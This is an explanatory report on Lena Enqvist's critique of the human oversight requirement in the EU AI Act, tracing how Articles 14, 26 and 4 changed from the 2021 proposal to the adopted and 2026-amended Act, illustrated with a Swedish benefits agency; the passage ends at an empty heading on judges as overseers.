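# Lena Enqvist's critique of human oversight and the final EU AI Act

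## The 2021 proposal and Enqvist's objections to it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. A July 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements. One of those requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to follow what a high-risk system does while it is in use, disregard its output and stop it. The requirement comes from ethics codes, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes human oversight as a "notorious centerpiece of ethical guidelines" as well as of legislation.

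In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (*Law, Innovation and Technology*, 15(2), 508–535), Enqvist (2023) examined the human oversight rule while it was still a proposal. She asked who must oversee what, and when, and warned against trusting the suppliers of AI systems too much.

Lena Enqvist is an associate professor at Umeå University in Sweden. She specialises in administrative law, the law that governs public authorities, and studies automation and AI in public decision-making. She took part in the university's *HYDE* project, which began in 2021. The project examined semi-automated decisions in law enforcement, social welfare and online moderation to clarify the responsibilities of people who use semi-automated systems. Strömgren's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making* reports that the Swedish Research Council funded the project with 5.8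 million kronor.

### The design of the proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into three classes of risk. The Commission wanted to prohibit uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could enter the market if they met mandatory requirements and passed a conformity assessment, a check made before the system is sold or used. For uses with a low or minimal risk, the Commission proposed little beyond some transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The proposal required human oversight only for high-risk systems.

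Article 6 classified AI systems as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system was a product such as a machine, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law already required an outside body to assess that product before sale. In the second, the system had a use listed in Annex III, which covered stand-alone uses that mainly affect fundamental rights, such as assessing whether someone is eligible for public benefits. In both cases, classification depended largely on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defined as the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

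The Commission took this scheme from EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer makes a product safe, documents its safety and supplies a manual, and the buyer follows the manual. In the proposal, the provider corresponds to the manufacturer and the user to the buyer. A provider is any person or body, public or private, that develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. A user is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The adopted Act calls the user a "deployer".

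An unemployment agency that buys software to assess claims is a user. If the agency develops the software itself for its own use, it is also a provider. Under Article 28, a user also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system or changes its intended purpose.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable human-machine interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Commission did not define "effectively". Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance with the whole chapter containing Article 14.

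Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph puts special weight on risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider first to reduce risks through design, then to add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then to give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be judged acceptable and disclosed to the user. An overseer in a benefits agency therefore starts with the risks left over from an assessment made elsewhere.

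Paragraph 3 concerns the oversight measures, the technical features and organisational steps that make oversight possible. The provider identifies these measures and either builds them into the system, where this is technically feasible, or leaves them for the user to implement. A stop control is an example of the first type, and a rule that a caseworker reviews every refusal is an example of the second. Because "either one or all" of the types was enough, a provider could in principle rely on built-in features alone and require nothing of the user's organisation. The 2021 paragraph also had no scale for how much oversight a system needs, whereas the adopted version, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

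Under paragraph 4 the measures must enable the overseers, "as appropriate to the circumstances", to do the following:

- fully understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance as soon as possible;
- remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
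- interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

These are all abilities, and paragraph 4 contains no duty to exercise them. An agency could therefore run a system with a working stop button that no employee ever has the time or authority to press. The paragraph requires even less on automation bias, because the measures only have to keep overseers aware of the tendency, and whether awareness helps is an empirical question.

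Paragraph 5 is much more concrete, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The measures must ensure that the user takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people have verified and confirmed it. Article 12 adds that the system's logs must identify those people. No other paragraph of Article 14 specifies how many people must oversee a system or when they must act.

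### What remained for the user

Article 29 requires users to follow the system's instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures, so a user who ignored one of these measures would be in breach. Users must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions of use". They must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and interrupt use after a serious incident or malfunction. They must also keep any logs under their control and ensure that any input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose.

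Article 29(2) then preserves the user's discretion "in organising its own resources and activities" to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The wording suggests that the user may decide how to carry out a measure, but not whether to do so. Even on that reading, the user still decides which staff to assign, how much time they get for each case and whether they may contradict the system, and Article 29 sets no minimum requirements for any of these.

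*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a commentary from the months after the proposal, concludes more bluntly that the text doesn't directly oblige users to ensure human oversight, only to follow the manual. This describes Article 29 correctly, but the manual can impose a heavy indirect duty, depending on what the provider wrote in it.

Recital 48 comes closest to setting a standard for the overseers themselves. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but create no duties. Under Recital 48, oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override, that it responds to its human operator, and that the overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority". No article of the proposal required users to give overseers this competence,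 training and authority. The recital also ties them to measures that the provider identifies before sale, and a software company can hardly give authority to its customer's employees.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* compares the published proposal with a stronger, leaked earlier draft, which required providers to specify organisational measures and users to follow them. Among other things, overseers were to be free to reject the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". That clause addressed a workplace pressure that no interface can remove. The published proposal left the matter to the user's discretion instead.

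The Commission expected users to spend money on oversight, although Article 29 of its proposal did not expressly require them to assign anyone to it. It estimated the cost in staff time at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use, which in most member states would pay for only part of one employee. By comparison, it estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for the supply of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000.

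### What, when and by whom

In her abstract, Enqvist describes the Commission's proposed requirement as the first in European law to be both general and "sharp worded" about human oversight of AI systems. She also sets out her three questions, points to "unclarities and gaps" in the proposal, and discusses the implications of "vesting too much trust in providers" to secure the infrastructure for oversight.

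The abstract does not link the questions to particular provisions or propose a remedy. It refers only to the Commission's proposal and does not mention the Council's 2022 amendments or the Parliament's 2023 amendments. The provisions under each question below were therefore chosen for this report, and the ambiguities come from this report's reading of the Commission's text, not from Enqvist's findings.

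Article 14 describes what people must oversee in several ways. Paragraph 1 refers to the system, paragraph 2 to risks, and paragraph 4 to both the system's operation and its individual outputs. Checking individual outputs can miss a fault in the system's operation. In a benefits agency, a caseworker who reviews one refusal can reverse it, but if the system wrongly refuses a certain group of applicants slightly more often than others, each refusal may look defensible and the fault will show only in the figures for thousands of cases. Paragraph 4 covers both reviewing outputs and monitoring operation in principle, but the phrase "as appropriate to the circumstances" leaves open which of these a given system's overseers must be equipped to do.

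The proposal requires overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but according to recital 47, some AI systems may be incomprehensible to natural persons or too complex for them. The two statements are compatible if an overseer needs to know only where the system is reliable and where it fails, not how it works internally. The Commission did not specify whether that is enough, and the cost of training an overseer depends on the answer.

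Paragraph 1 requires oversight while the system is in use, which could mean approval before an output takes effect, observation while the system runs, or review afterwards. Paragraph 4 includes elements of all three, since a person can decline to use an output, interrupt an operation or reverse a result. For someone who depends on a benefit, a check before it is refused is a very different protection from a correction some months later. Only the two-person rule for biometric matches requires a check before anyone acts.

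Providers identify the oversight measures before the system reaches its first user, but some systems continue to learn afterwards. Under recital 66, changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed in the original conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they trigger no new assessment. The duty to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle partly offsets this, since the provider must revisit risks as experience with the system accumulates.

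The Commission's proposal refers to "the individuals to whom human oversight is assigned" but does not say who assigns it. Article 29 implies that the user does. The overseer might be the caseworker who handles the claim, a supervisor or a technical unit, and one person is enough except under the biometric rule. Article 9 requires providers to give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected of the user. A provider must therefore make assumptions about the people who will operate its system, but the proposal does not require the user to employ people who meet those assumptions.

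### Trust in providers

The sharpest criticism in Enqvist's abstract is that the proposal places too much trust in providers, and much in the proposal's text supports it. The provider states the intended purpose, identifies the oversight measures and writes the instructions that define most of the user's duties. For most Annex III systems, it would also carry out the conformity assessment itself. Recital 64 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, where an independent body should take part, but under Article 43 a provider that had applied harmonised standards could choose an internal check there too. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and under Article 40 a system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

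The Commission justified this arrangement on the grounds that providers know their systems best and that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules on interface design. It also argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, so internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards were a reasonable start. Providers would have to document their compliance, register Annex III systems in a public EU database, prove conformity to an authority on request, and correct or withdraw systems that did not comply.

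Even so, a company that sells the same system to forty agencies cannot know how many claims each caseworker handles in a day, or what happens to one who often disagrees with the software. It also has a commercial reason to require little oversight in the manual, since demanding oversight makes a system more expensive to run. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that if a provider willing to take regulatory risks does not prescribe rigorous oversight, a user who follows the instructions is not liable for its absence. An authority could still act against the provider, but it would first have to find out that the instructions were too weak, probably after the system had affected people. The strength of Enqvist's objection therefore depends largely on enforcement, and on whether the law gives users a duty of their own, independent of the manual.

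Her abstract does not distribute the "unclarities and gaps" among her questions. Taken together, the questions and the charge support a list of four concerns:

1. The proposal leaves it insufficiently clear what people must oversee.
2. It leaves it insufficiently clear when they must exercise oversight.
3. It leaves it insufficiently clear who must exercise it.
4. It places too much trust in providers to secure the infrastructure on which the oversight of high-risk systems depends.

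## What Article 14 of the adopted Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the adopted Act keeps the five-paragraph structure of the 2021 proposal and much of its wording. The European Commission's consolidated version of July 2026 shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 14. Enqvist published her article before the negotiations ended, so she did not make the judgements below about whether the Act meets her concerns.

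| Paragraph | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Same in substance |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Same in substance |
| 3 | No scale for the amount of oversight | Measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
| 4, opening | The measures enable overseers to act, "as appropriate to the circumstances" | The deployer must receive the system in a form that enables overseers to act, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
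| 4(a) | Overseers "fully understand" capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| 4(e) | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must halt "in a safe state" |
| 5 | Two people verify and confirm a biometric match | Two people do so separately, with an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum |

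### Where the changes came from

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, compared the Commission's text with the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2023 and with the provisional agreement that followed. They left out the drafts of the French and Czech presidencies of the Council, which represents the member states, because Parliament had taken up most of the amendments in those drafts. A change they credit to Parliament may therefore have started in the Council.

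The proportionality rule in paragraph 3 is the largest addition. Parliament wanted a proportionality test in paragraph 1, where it would have qualified the basic duty to design systems that people can effectively oversee. The negotiators moved most of it to paragraph 3, where it governs the choice of oversight measures without changing the basic duty. Software that refuses benefit claims automatically should therefore need stronger measures than software that only sorts claims for a caseworker to read, even if both are high-risk.

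It is hard to say how much stronger oversight must be, because Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention, but does not set out levels. Griesel and Matschak expect providers to turn to a draft international standard whose scale runs from no automation to systems that can change their own goals without outside control. They also argue that the test leaves little room for light oversight, since Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Citing Enqvist, they add that stricter oversight is conceivable where a system's other risk controls are not promising enough.

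Paragraph 4 now requires that the system be provided to the deployer in a way that gives the people overseeing it the listed abilities. In the 2021 proposal, the oversight measures had to provide those abilities. If an agency receives software whose scores its caseworkers cannot interpret, it can now argue that the product itself falls short, whatever procedure the manual prescribes.

The change probably came from the Council of the EU. The summary at the start of its negotiating text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), mentions additions to Articles 13 and 14 for "more effective cooperation between providers and users". The new opening fits that description, but the summary does not list the individual additions.

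Griesel and Matschak trace the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" to the negotiating positions of both the Council and Parliament. The qualifier in the 2021 proposal already let a provider adapt the list of abilities to the situation. The word "proportionate" arguably also lets the provider weigh a measure's burden against its benefit, but the Act does not explain how to do this.

Parliament proposed replacing "fully" understanding the system with "sufficiently" understanding it, and the negotiators settled on "properly". Griesel and Matschak, citing Enqvist, say the wording changed because complete understanding is hardly feasible with partly autonomous systems. An overseer may now need to know that the software is unreliable for applicants with irregular incomes, but not how it calculates each score. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), which turned the Commission's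 list into practical steps, had already interpreted "fully understand" similarly on the technical side, expecting engineers to describe accurately what a system can and cannot do.

The "safe state" wording already appeared in Parliament's version. Griesel and Matschak illustrate its use with a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where simply switching the system off could be fatal. Parliament also wanted an exception to the stop function where human interference would increase the risks or worsen performance, but the negotiators dropped it. Griesel and Matschak regret this because they doubt that humans are better than AI at medical decisions that demand particular precision or speed. A provider might still reach the same result by relying on the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

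### What people must oversee

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, conclude that the Act does not define what people must oversee. They consider this consistent with the proportionality principle, since what must be overseen will vary with the system, its risks and its context. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle commentary by practising lawyers, similarly finds that the Act is clear about its aims but less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

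Paragraph 4 covers two objects of oversight fairly well. Overseers must be able to interpret single outputs and disregard, override or reverse them, and to monitor the system's general operation and interrupt it. The system's effects on rights appear only in paragraph 2, as part of the aim of oversight, and none of the abilities listed in paragraph 4 refers to them directly.

The omission matters when a system does harm while working normally. Suppose benefits software has refused single parents slightly too often since its first day. An overseer watching for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" may see nothing unusual, because the error is part of the system's ordinary behaviour. The pattern would count as unexpected only if someone had established what refusal rate to expect.

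Under *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people should be able to oversee how AI systems function, keep their use in line with the intended purpose, and make sure that somebody deals with their impacts from development to retirement. The corresponding 2021 recital mentioned only functioning. The addition supports reading Article 14 to include effects on rights, but the recital is not binding and does not specify who should address the impacts.

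Article 13 is binding and more practical. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must still describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs. They must also state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which use may endanger fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must report how the system performs for the specific persons or groups it will be used on. An agency could then compare its own refusals of single parents with the results expected from the provider's tests.

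However, Article 13 does not require the provider to state whether overseers should concentrate on outputs, operation or effects. In practice, the provider decides this when it chooses the measures, so the answer will differ between manuals. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the provider chooses without fully knowing the setting in which the system will run. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which can bring in information from deployers, but it does not require providers and deployers to cooperate before first use. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that they do so anyway, because general technical measures cannot cover every local form of discrimination.

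The purpose of oversight also affects what is overseen. Legal scholars often treat human oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy, or self-determination. Corrêa and colleagues count Enqvist among these scholars. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the Commission's 2020 White Paper also made this connection. Article 14(2) instead ties oversight to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act does not explicitly state autonomy as its aim.

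This is right about Article 14, though the recitals are less strict. Recital 6 of the Act calls for AI to be a "human-centric technology" that serves people as a tool, and recital 27 mentions personal autonomy in summarising the 2019 guidelines. The difference matters in practice when a system is more accurate than the people who check it. If caseworkers introduce more errors than they correct, the aim of reducing risk is a reason to limit their interventions. A claimant who wants a person to decide the case, however accurate the software is, would need to argue from autonomy or dignity, which Article 14 does little to support except through fundamental rights.

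The changes therefore partly address Enqvist's "what" concern. The Act no longer requires a full understanding that overseers could not achieve, and it gives a basis for deciding how strong the oversight measures must be. But an agency still cannot tell from Article 14 whether it must check individual refusals, the pattern across thousands of them, or both.

### When oversight must happen

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), says human judgement can enter automated decision-making during design, real-time monitoring and audits after the decision. Article 14(1) covers "the period in which the system is in use". Corrêa and colleagues find this phrase unhelpful by itself, so they read it with the rest of the article and the continuous risk management that Article 9 requires. They conclude that overseers must be able to act at any time from first use until shutdown.

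Oversight can be permanently available without a person reviewing every decision. No general rule in the Act requires such review, though a deployer may choose it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines courts that might assign oversight to the judges who use a decision support system. Each judge would review every output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. A benefits agency could instead let refusals take effect and have a supervisor check a sample each month. Article 14 does not rule out that arrangement if it is commensurate with the risks.

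The Commission considered firmer rules before drafting its proposal. Griesel and Matschak recount that its 2020 White Paper listed several possible forms of oversight. An output might take effect only after a person had reviewed and validated it, or immediately, with later review possible. A person might also monitor the system in real time and be able to switch it off. Neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendments generally required prior review. Griesel and Matschak call the lack of specific rules on the frequency and scope of human involvement a missed chance.

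The expert group behind the 2019 guidelines considered human intervention in every decision cycle neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A system that controls part of an electricity grid may act too quickly for anyone to approve each step. This is a reason not to require prior review for all systems, but the Act could still have required it for narrower groups of decisions, such as refusals of benefits.

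Data protection law fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and recital 10 of the AI Act leaves such rights intact. Corrêa and colleagues note that EU data protection authorities consider this intervention meaningful only if the person intervening has the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, a caseworker who just signs each refusal adds a "token gesture", and the decision still counts as solely automated. The right is narrower than a duty to review every output, because it does not cover decisions over which a person has real influence.

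Corrêa and colleagues cite Enqvist for two further uncertainties that they find unresolved in the adopted text: how long a human intervention should last, and what should trigger or intensify it. They accept that a law covering so many kinds of system could not set a number of minutes, but they think it could have required that overseers have enough time for the system in question. If an agency allows forty seconds per claim, its caseworkers may have every ability listed in paragraph 4 and still lack the time to use them.

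To reduce over-reliance on the system, a deployer may want caseworkers to form their own view of a claim before they see the software's recommendation. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the provider can make this impossible by designing an interface that shows the recommendation first. They propose flexible interfaces that let deployers choose when the human check happens, and internal protocols on its timing and duration, but the Act does not expressly require either.

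The Act's closest answer to what should trigger intervention is in Recital 73, which calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". One such mechanism would be a warning that a claim lies outside the range of the system's test data. The 2021 version of paragraph 4(a), which *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* quotes, expected overseers to be able to detect and address problems "as soon as possible", but the negotiators removed those words from the Act's binding text. The Act is hardly clearer than the proposal on Enqvist's general question of when people must step in.

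### The two-person rule for biometric matches

Paragraph 5 still requires at least two people to confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. They must now verify the match separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority. Recital 73 bases the rule on the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

The word "separately" makes the rule stricter, because it no longer seems to be enough for two people to glance at the same screen together. Recital 73 makes the rule easier to follow. The two people may work for the same organisation or for different ones, and one of them may be the system's operator. It may also be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

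The adopted text makes an exception to the requirement of two separate verifications in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Griesel and Matschak report that the Czech presidency had proposed such an exception for border control, so the final version is considerably broader. The Council of the EU's 2022 summary mentions a general wish to give law enforcement authorities more flexibility in using high-risk systems.

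The exception covers public authorities that have strong reasons to use this technology and can do serious harm with a false match, for example by arresting the wrong person. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position in 2021, which Griesel and Matschak recount, that a human should always make the final decision in law enforcement, migration and asylum.

Some human oversight remains under the exception. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and Articles 5 and 26 forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote biometric match. But one officer's confirmation may be enough where the 2021 proposal required two. The negotiators thus allowed national legislatures to weaken the only paragraph of Article 14 that had precisely answered Enqvist's question about when oversight must take place.

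## Who must oversee: deployers, competence and AI literacy

Article 14 obliges providers to design systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 obliges deployers to appoint people to oversee them. In the 2021 proposal, only recital 48, which was not binding, mentioned an overseer's competence, training and authority. The adopted Act requires deployers to appoint overseers who have all three. Again, Enqvist did not make the comparisons below between the adopted Act and her 2023 concerns.

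### What Article 26 requires

Article 26(1), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. This continues the approach of the 2021 proposal, in which most of the user's duties came from the manual.

Paragraph 2 departs from that approach by requiring deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty does not depend on the manual, so an agency must still appoint people who can do the job even if its supplier wrote nothing about staffing. This addresses the early objection that users had no direct duty to ensure oversight. It also partly addresses Enqvist's criticism that the proposal trusted providers too much, because it places the duty on the employer, who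 can give staff time and authority.

Under paragraph 3, the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 do not affect the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. This probably means that an agency may choose between a caseworker, a supervisor and a specialist unit, as long as the people it chooses meet the conditions in paragraph 2. A deployer might read paragraph 3 literally and argue that it may staff oversight however it likes, but paragraph 2 would then require almost nothing.

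Under paragraph 5, deployers must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The 2021 proposal required them to inform only the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, deployers must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

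Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before subjecting workers to a high-risk system, employers must inform them and their representatives. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect must generally request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest.

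### Competence, training, authority and support

The Act does not define any of the four things an overseer must have. It sets no level of competence, no hours of training and no ratio of overseers to decisions. An agency could assign one trained person to oversee a system that handles 50,000 claims a year, and Article 26 contains no figure for judging whether one is enough.

The word "necessary" still provides some standard, because competence must be necessary for a task. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret an output and decide to disregard it. Someone who can't do this with the system they oversee lacks the necessary competence, even if they have attended training courses. Fixed figures would not work well in a law that covers both medical devices and benefits software, but without them, a deployer may not learn whether it has done enough until an authority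 or a court examines its arrangements.

Developers face the same uncertainty. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for checking hiring systems, including what level of AI literacy overseers need to take part effectively in decisions and monitoring. This question appears under Article 14, so the provider would answer it first. If the provider writes a training requirement into the instructions, Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow it.

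*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more practical interpretation, in which competence comes from training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. Authority means that overseers know they may override the system and that doing so will not harm their careers under a productivity target. By this standard, an agency that ranks caseworkers by the number of claims they close each day could deny them authority in practice, even if its written policy lets them disagree with the software. The leaked draft of the 2021 proposal expressly protected overseers from negative consequences, but the adopted Act does not, so a caseworker would have to derive that protection from the words "authority" and "support".

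### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 contains a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and be aware of their risks. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A company whose staff draft routine letters with a chatbot would normally fall under Article 4 but not Article 26.

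The final AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf had sufficient AI literacy. This duty applied from 2 February 2025.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 4, effective 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of the same other people. They must still take into account these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected. Under a new sentence, they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

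The old duty already required only best efforts, but an authority could ask whether the measures were likely to bring staff to a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now it can ask only whether the employer took measures that support learning, and even a weak course might meet that test. According to Recital 8 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duty was changed because strict duties did not suit every provider and deployer and placed an extra burden on smaller companies in particular.

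The new Article 4 also requires the Commission and the member states to support the efforts of providers and deployers. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

| | Article 4 as adopted | Article 4 as amended | Article 26(2) |
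|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Same | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| Whom it covers | Staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf | Same | People assigned to oversight |
| What it requires | Best efforts to ensure a sufficient level of literacy | Measures that support the development of literacy | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
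| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend Article 26, so deployers must still appoint competent overseers. The new sentence about individual literacy limits only the general duty in Article 4. A deployer doesn't have to guarantee that every employee reaches a particular level of AI literacy. It cannot use that limit to justify appointing an overseer who is untrained or knows too little for the task. The two duties overlap in recital 91 of the Act, under which an overseer's competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy.

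The European Union also added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. These guidelines could explain what competence or support means in practice. Until Article 26 starts to apply, only the weaker of the two duties, the one on literacy, is in force.

### Authorities that buy their systems

Enqvist returned to the Act in *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* (2024), an article on social security that uses the provisional text of February 2024. She compares two kinds of system. One decides claims by itself using fixed rules written by people, as the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's system does in about 65 to 71 percent of parental benefit cases. The other uses machine learning to help caseworkers decide.

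Enqvist concludes that rule-based software will probably fall outside the Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. The duty to appoint overseers may therefore apply to AI that advises a caseworker but not to rule-based software that decides without one, although data protection law still restricts such software. One of her examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's incomes and issued around 433,000 faulty debt notices before the government scrapped it in 2020. Averaging is a fixed calculation, so a similar scheme in the EU might not fall under Article 26.

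Enqvist finds that providers bear by far the largest share of the Act's duties for machine-learning systems. Public authorities might therefore avoid the most extensive requirements by buying systems instead of developing them, and she warns that this could open gaps in accountability and legitimacy. Under data protection law, by contrast, an authority that processes personal data has the same responsibilities when it uses a system, whether or not it built that system.

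When an authority buys a system, the vendor still has to fulfil the provider's duties. But a claimant can usually challenge a public authority through appeals and complaints that are not available against a software company. The concern is therefore partly about who answers to the public for design choices.

Enqvist also identifies limits to this way out. An authority that has a tailor-made system developed and puts it into service under its own name is itself a provider. An authority that buys a finished system can become one in three ways:

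- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

These rules were in Article 28 of the text Enqvist cites and are now in Article 25. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Enqvist considers the term unclear but expects that authorities would often have to modify software to fit their own benefits work. They may also need to train a purchased system further.

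An agency therefore cannot always avoid the provider's duties by buying a product. However, the same rule gives the agency a reason to leave the product unchanged, even where adapting it to local claimants would make it more accurate.

In 2026, the European Union made it somewhat easier to take on the role of provider for an existing system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must, where relevant, give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

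### An example from a benefits agency

Enqvist describes SAMU, a Swedish machine-learning system that helps caseworkers decide on sickness benefits by highlighting passages in medical certificates that are relevant to a claimant's ability to work. She is unsure whether it is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, and highlighting evidence may not be close enough to that evaluation to count.

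Article 6(3) of the adopted Act adds to the doubt because it exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including systems that only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. A caseworker's presence would not be enough for an exemption. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that a system remains high-risk if the person between it and the decision can't in fact overturn the output. The rest of the example assumes that the system is high-risk, as Enqvist does for most systems of this type.

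As the provider, the vendor must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, document the system and carry out the conformity assessment. It must also design the system so that overseers can understand the highlights and disregard them. It must describe the oversight measures in the instructions and, if the system is known to miss evidence in handwritten certificates, disclose that.

The agency is the deployer, and it has duties at several stages:

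- Before first use, it checks that the system is in the EU database and registers its own use. It assesses the impact on fundamental rights, uses the vendor's information in any data protection assessment, and appoints competent overseers.
- While the system runs, it follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps the logs under its control and suspends use if it has reason to suspect a risk.
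- It tells claimants that it uses the system to help decide their cases, and explains its decisions to those who have a right to an explanation.

Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended, governs the fundamental rights impact assessment. The agency must describe where in its procedure it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how it will implement the oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Enqvist's summary of the assessment includes environmental consequences, but the adopted article does not.

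The agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, which lets the authority question a weak oversight plan early. Since July 2026, the agency may refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, must provide a template questionnaire.

Article 86 gives a claimant the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the agency if it refuses their claim on the basis of the system's output and they consider that the refusal harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The agency might reply that its caseworker read the whole certificate and did not base the refusal on the highlights. A claimant would find this hard to disprove, because only the caseworker knows how much they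 read beyond the highlights.

The Act places no duties on the caseworker, because Article 26 applies to the agency, which uses the system under its own authority. A caseworker's personal duty to read certificates carefully has to come from national administrative law, the employment contract or the agency's instructions. Using the system does not automatically make the caseworker its overseer, since the agency may assign that role to someone else. Enqvist asks who must oversee, and the Act makes the deployer responsible for choosing that person but does not specify which employee it should choose.

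### Judges as overseers

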